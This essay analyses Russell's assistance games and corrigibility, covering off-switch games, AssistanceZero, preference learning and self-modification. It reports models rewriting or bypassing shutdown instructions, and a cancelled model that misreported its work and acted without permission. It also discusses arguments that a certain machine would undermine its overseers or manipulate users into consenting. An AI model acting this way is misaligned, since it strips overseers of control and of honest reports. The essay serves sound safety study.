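Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown that a programming error could make a machine disregard what a human tells it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty machine is still unsure, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so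 it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

The bad outcome then happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's expected utility by 2.5, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases together. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey, the human can get an expected utility of 0.9, but only if the machine cannot avoid the situation in which she could press the switch. Carey argues that the switch is for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the machine having the right model of human preferences.

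*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes this further by proposing to weight deference and access to the switch so far above the machine's ordinary task that no success at the task could make up for a failure to defer. In a one-round game, such a machine always waits for the human, whatever each of them knows. This gives up Russell's hope that uncertainty alone would lead to deference, and developers still have to teach the machine correctly what counts as deferring.

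### "Old and crotchety"

Carroll thought the proposal resembled Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a prior and updates it on evidence. He asked whether such systems would become less uncertain over time and "grow old and crotchety". The worked example supports his question, because the robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more certain. When the probability of a bad outcome falls from 20% to 1%, the human error rate it will tolerate falls from 43% to 3%.

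Russell agreed that this would happen "in a sense", but thought a machine was very unlikely to get close to certainty. People have never experienced most possible futures, so there is no evidence about how they would like them. Nobody knows, for example, what colour people would prefer the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it. He added that Bayesian learning reaches certainty only when it is correct, as long as the prior covers every possible structure of human preferences, which he admitted was "a tall order".

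It is easy to see what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a robot cook considers only two possibilities: that its owner likes spicy food and will choose it 80% of the time, or that she dislikes it and will choose it 20% of the time. In fact she likes it only in cold weather. Over 100 meals she chooses spicy food 60 times and mild food 40 times. If the robot started with even odds, the odds that she likes spicy food are now

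(0.8/0.2)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.8)⁴⁰ = 4²⁰

or about a trillion to one. The robot is almost certain of something false. When she asks for a salad in July, it puts this down to the 20% of occasions on which people who like spicy food choose something else. More evidence will not help, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a number that depends on the evidence, and the truth started at zero.

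A broader prior would include the weather, but also a huge number of other possibilities. Carey argues that exact Bayesian reasoning about all of them is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which could leave out something important.

Russell was not very worried about a machine that became certain and was right. It would stop asking permission because it would know the answer. He compared it to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what Bertie Wooster wants better than Bertie does. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, sees a reason to worry even then, because a machine that regards both its goal and its own competence as settled sees no benefit in human oversight, only a risk of being overruled. Even if its goal is human welfare, it has a reason to weaken the control of the few people who hold the switch, and it can do so without hurting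 anyone. Jeeves does something similar when he manipulates Bertie and gets rid of clothes that Bertie likes. Clark accepts that a machine that is really uncertain would prefer to defer under conditions like those of the off-switch game.

### From grid worlds to Minecraft

Carroll asked whether Russell had written programs of this kind and watched them behave. "Yes, in tiny little worlds", Russell replied. His group had put a simulated human and robot on a small grid and calculated the best behaviour for both. The human taught the robot, for example by leading it around and showing it a pit to avoid. In some versions the robot asked permission, and in others the two worked out a protocol in which the robot asked a question and the human answered yes or no.

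Teaching is important because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, the same action may be best under two different goals, so a robot that only sees a person take it cannot be certain which goal she has. To make her goal clear, she may have to do something she would not otherwise do, such as pointing out the pit.

Experiments in grid worlds were a long way from producing a useful assistant. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). In their game, a version of the video game Minecraft, a human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both can place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. They share a score, which rises by one point for each correct change and falls by one for each incorrect change.

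PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead adapts AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. It uses one neural network to predict the finished house and what the human will do next, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

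Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human based on recordings of five people. The simulated human needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers first train chatbots on example answers, built about 3% and saved only four actions. Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

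This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while it is unsure of its goal, and that it can learn a lot from a small correction. It is much weaker evidence about the off switch, because the game did not have one and the penalty for a mistake was only one point. The researchers also avoided the problem of the prior, since the houses used for training and testing came from the same collection, and no such collection exists for human preferences about the future.

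Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help over a whole conversation, and another model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. They contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. This method can reward a model for fooling the raters and gives it little reason to ask what the user meant.

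### Written guidance for today's models

AI companies also try to guide their models with written principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's principles in October 2026. Part of it is close to Russell's thinking, since OpenAI wants its models to go beyond literal instructions and understand people's intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how the models should use conversations, memories and other context to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

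The big difference is that Russell wanted deference to follow from the machine's uncertainty, while OpenAI writes it down as rules and trains its models to comply. The rules set firm boundaries, establish a chain of command that settles which instructions take priority, and require models to remain under human oversight. This approach is attractive given Carey's and Neth's objections, because a model that has learned to accept oversight as a rule need not first work out whether the human is likely to be right. But the rule protects people only if the training works, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

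## What human preferences are, and whether a machine can be held to them

Russell's machine is supposed to learn what people want, so people must want something definite enough to learn. On Mindscape, Carroll asked whether it is clear what a human preference is. In the standard model the question hardly comes up, because someone programs the machine's preferences into it as a utility function. He said people don't know all their own preferences, and that their preferences may change or contradict each other.

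### Preferences people don't know they have

Russell uses the durian, a very smelly fruit that some people love and others can't bear, to show that people can be ignorant of their own preferences. He told Carroll that passengers on one flight mutinied over a cargo of durian and forced the captain to go back and unload it. Russell had never smelled one, so he didn't know whether he would love it or hate it, and he couldn't have found out by thinking harder. The philosopher L. A. Paul, an earlier guest of Carroll's, uses the same fruit in *Transformative Experience*, her book about experiences that people cannot properly judge until they have had them. Russell's more practical example is a 16-year-old who must choose between becoming a coal miner and becoming a librarian. He may have a few images of each job in mind, but little idea how much he would enjoy either.

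Russell uses these examples to argue that a machine will never be certain about human preferences. They also pose a problem for the off-switch game, in which the robot gains by asking because the human knows what the action is worth to her. Suppose a durian is worth +10 to her if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, with even odds. If the robot asks whether she wants one, she can only guess, and eating it is worth 0 on average. If the robot first offers her a small taste, which lowers her utility by 1, she will eat the rest only if she likes it, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4.

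A helpful machine would therefore have to suggest experiments as well as ask questions. The 16-year-old would learn something from a week in a library. But nobody can spend a trial week in a world run by superintelligent machines, and the human at the switch may know little more than the robot about so large a choice.

### Preferences that conflict

Russell thought experiments on choices about money fairly well supported the idea that people rank outcomes consistently, though people don't quite obey the other axioms of rational choice. He described the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between an experiencing self, which feels pleasure and pain from moment to moment, and a remembering self, which judges the experience afterwards. In standard economic theory the remembering self should add up the moments, but in practice it gives most weight to the most intense moment and the last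 one, a pattern known as peak-end theory.

Suppose a dental patient rates her pain every minute. A short visit has five minutes at 8 out of 10. A long visit has the same five minutes, followed by five more at 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The long visit adds up to 60 points of pain and the short one to 40. But if her memory averages the worst moment and the last, she will remember the short visit as an 8 and the long one as a 5, and next time she will ask for the long one. A robot dentist must then either learn from her choices and cause her more pain, or minimize her total pain and overrule her.

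Russell suggested that the remembering self may be rational, because a bad memory can hurt for the rest of a person's life. By that reasoning, the longer dental visit is better for the patient only if she recalls it often enough. If each recollection hurts a tenth as much as the remembered rating, the long visit saves her 0.3 points each time, and she must recall it 67 times to make up for the extra 20 points of pain. That is a lot for a dental appointment, but not for the worst experience of someone's life, which is the kind of memory Russell had in mind.

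Russell had no such defence for preferences that run in a circle. Whichever pizza the machine brings, the diner will prefer another, and he admitted that no machine could satisfy her. It could still make sure she got some pizza, since she presumably prefers any pizza to starving. He makes a similar point about ethics in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, where he says that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma." This is a sensible limit on what the machine has to know, but it protects people from extinction better than from a long series of smaller decisions made against their wishes.

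People's mistakes also make their preferences hard to infer. When a chess player gives away her queen, she has probably blundered, but she may be letting a child win. Someone who always picks the best option by one ranking behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the reverse ranking, so a machine can't tell them apart by observation alone. It needs some assumption about how people go wrong before it can learn what they want. People who always choose what they like least are implausible, but the same problem arises in subtler cases, such as whether a man who buys cigarettes every day wants to smoke or wants to stop.

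### Preferences that change

Russell's idealized model assumes that people's preferences are stable and consistent. He told Carroll that the gap between this model and real people was probably "conceptually, the most difficult part" of his research programme. He found stability especially hard because what someone wants for tomorrow may change by the time tomorrow comes, and the machine then has to decide whether to satisfy the earlier preference or the later one.

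He also asked what would stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Imagine an assistant with two plans for a man who wants to write a novel. It can help him write, with a 30% chance of success, or it can gradually get him to prefer watching game shows, which always works. Give a satisfied preference a utility of 1 and an unsatisfied one 0:

| Plan | Judged by what he wants now | Judged by what he will want afterwards |
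|---|---|---|
| Help with the novel | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Turn him into a game-show fan | 0 | 1 |

A machine that counts his later preferences will choose the game shows. Counting only his present ones prevents this, but would also commit the 16-year-old to whatever he wants at 16. Russell pointed out that nobody is born with a complex set of preferences. People get them from parents, teachers, friends and jobs, and are often glad of it later. A machine would need to tell teaching from manipulation, and the ranking of outcomes in an assistance game is not enough to distinguish them.

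Asking permission may not draw that line either. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines an assistant trained to get users' consent before it does anything important. It builds an emotional rapport with them because trusting users are easier to assist. They begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused, even though the assistant never breaks its rule.

### Is there one ranking to learn?

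Spizzirri doubts that people have a single ranking of outcomes for a machine to find, even a hidden, muddled or changing one. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, so if Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The machine in such a game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one.

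Russell answers a related objection in Noema, which had argued that AI must recognize plural belief systems and incommensurate cultures. He does not disagree, but calls this "far from impossible to handle", and starts from a simple AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. Such an AI can handle disagreement between people by giving them different things, but Berlin's problem can arise within one person. Adding up utilities also assumes that each person already has a single number for each outcome, on a scale comparable with everyone else's.

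Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reply more directly by changing the mathematics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they give the human several utility functions and let her say that two options are incomparable. They first show what goes wrong if she can't say so. A woman deciding whether to accept a job abroad might score going at 8 for her career and 2 for her family, and staying at 3 and 6. If someone forces her to choose, she has to weigh career against family, and the weights vary with her mood. If the weight on her career varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on her family, she will choose to go about 64% of the time.

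A robot that expects a single ranking will conclude that she often makes mistakes. If it has settled on equal weights, it values going at 5 and staying at 4.5. Asking her is worth about 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 4.5 = 4.82, less than the 5 for going, so it accepts the job for her without asking. The robot has mistaken a hard choice for a careless one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers collect training data for language models in much the same way, by making people pick the better of two answers, and they call the procedure "flawed from the start". Adding a button for "can't compare" would be an easy improvement.

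In their rebuilt game, the robot keeps the two scores separate, and one option beats another only if it is better without any trade-off between them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, no other move beats deferring to her. But in the example, nothing beats accepting the job at once either, since that is better for her career and worse for her family, so the proof allows the robot to ask her first without requiring it to. They say that a robot facing incomparable actions stays undecided and does nothing, which is not always safe.

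Spizzirri anticipates this kind of reply. He argues that keeping several scores only postpones the problem, because the machine must still choose one action. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which he says does not scale. Having to ask is not much of a problem for Russell, though. A machine could ask about emigration and choose a breakfast cereal at random. The difficulty is deciding which choices are important enough to ask about, and a machine that makes millions of small decisions could affect people's lives a good deal without ever having to ask.

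### Could the machine edit its own motives?

Even if people's preferences were clear, a machine might not keep following them. Carroll asked how anyone could be sure that a superintelligent AI would not change its own preferences, since its basic motives might be "subject to editing on their own part".

Russell replied that computer scientists can already prove that programs meet a specification, even programs that learn. The usual theorem says that performance will be within a small margin, ε, of the desired level with very high probability. A simple relative of these theorems concerns a finished spam filter that its developers test on n emails picked at random. The error rate they measure will be within ε of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

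n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Getting within one percentage point with 99.9% probability takes about 38,000 emails. Russell's goal is much more ambitious. He wants to prove that a machine as a whole will follow his principles however good its learning parts become, and that its software can never overwrite its own "constitution".

The spam theorem holds only if future emails resemble the test emails, and spammers who study the filter will make sure they don't. A powerful machine's actions would similarly change the world it works in, so that it no longer matched the test conditions. Proofs that a program cannot write to a certain part of its memory don't depend on such a match, but they guarantee less about how the program will behave.

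Another reason to expect a machine to keep its objective, which Russell did not give Carroll, is that it evaluates any plan, including a plan to rewrite itself, by the objective it has at the time. If its objective is to satisfy people and it predicts that the rewritten version would pursue only easy tasks, it will rate the rewrite as a bad plan. This gives some protection against deliberate changes if the machine started with the right objective, but none against accidental ones.

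Language models have already tampered with rules about their own operation. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which a model working through several tasks learned during the first that starting the next would lead to its shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models were more likely to resist when an explicit instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over a user's requests, than when it was in the user's message. The models changed an instruction in their surroundings, not their own motives, but the experiment gives a practical reason to want the kind of protected constitution Russell proposes, which these systems lacked.

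Russell pointed out the largest gap in his answer. Developers would also have to prove that the software could never convince a human to overwrite the constitution, which he called much more difficult. He compared this to side channels in computer security. Even if a protocol is provably secure, a spy can find out what someone is typing by bouncing a laser off the office window and picking up the sound of the keys. An AI that talks to people has a side channel through them, and Russell said that channel must be "somehow cut off".

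It is hard to see how to prevent the machine from persuading people, since Russell's machine has to talk to them to describe its plans, ask questions and accept corrections. Garber and colleagues found that deference works best when the machine can tell the human everything it has observed. Restricting what the machine may say would make persuasion harder, but it would leave the person who can switch it off less able to judge whether to do so. Developers could more easily restrict what a persuaded person can do, for example by requiring several people to approve any change to the constitution. This would make persuasion harder but not impossible.

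### Russell on "alignment" in 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Pearl thinks the model "mostly just screwed up" and had not gone rogue, but Russell had hoped that a machine uncertain about human preferences would ask permission.

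In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the cancellation, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, he said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it. He thinks the word leads people to believe the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and leave it to run on its own.

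This restates his position of 2020, though it sounds like a retreat. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported his argument that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal and exception, or even know what the right ones are. He told Carroll a few months later that a machine was very unlikely to become certain of human preferences. His proposal never required perfect alignment, because it is a plan for machines designed to treat their model of people as incomplete. The regret about the word is newer. Carroll had objected to "value alignment" in 2023 for a different reason, that machines don't have values.

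Russell also emphasized government's role more in 2026. InternetUA reports that he criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and instead called for compulsory state certification before a model goes on the market, as with passenger aircraft. Inspectors would need a complete theory of human preferences to certify that a model serves people well in general, but not to check whether it asks before it acts.

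### Abundance and shoelaces

Carroll ended by asking what AI might look like in 50 years. Russell said that if people keep control of it, AI and robots could give everyone the standard of living that well-off people in the West take for granted. He put this at a tenfold increase in world output, with a present value of about $13,500 trillion. He did not show the calculation, but the figure fits an economy that grows from $75 trillion a year to $750 trillion and stays there. The extra $675 trillion a year, discounted at 5%, is worth 675 / 0.05 = 13,500 trillion today. That assumes the increase comes at once. If it took 50 years to arrive, its present value would be about $1,200 trillion, still far more than the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars people were then talking about investing.

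Russell thought such wealth could end the fight over "the wherewithal of life", one of the main reasons people have killed each other, though he did not expect it to end wars over religion. Even with higher output, people would still have to decide who gets what, and some things they fight over, such as a particular piece of land, would remain scarce.

He was more worried about what people would do with themselves once machines could do everything better. He assumed that people do not want "idle enfeeblement", a life on the couch in which they learn and attempt nothing, and that machines that understood their preferences would know this. At some point the machines would have to say "we're not going to keep tying your shoelaces for you".

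That refusal would be hard to reconcile with the rest of his proposal. A man may want his shoelaces tied each morning and also want, when he thinks about his life as a whole, to be someone who can tie them. If the machine does what he asks every day, he loses the ability, but if it refuses, it overrules a clear instruction based on its own judgment of what he really wants. Russell expected people to have "an interesting discussion" about this in a few decades, but they would need to have it before they depended on the machines too much to accept a refusal.
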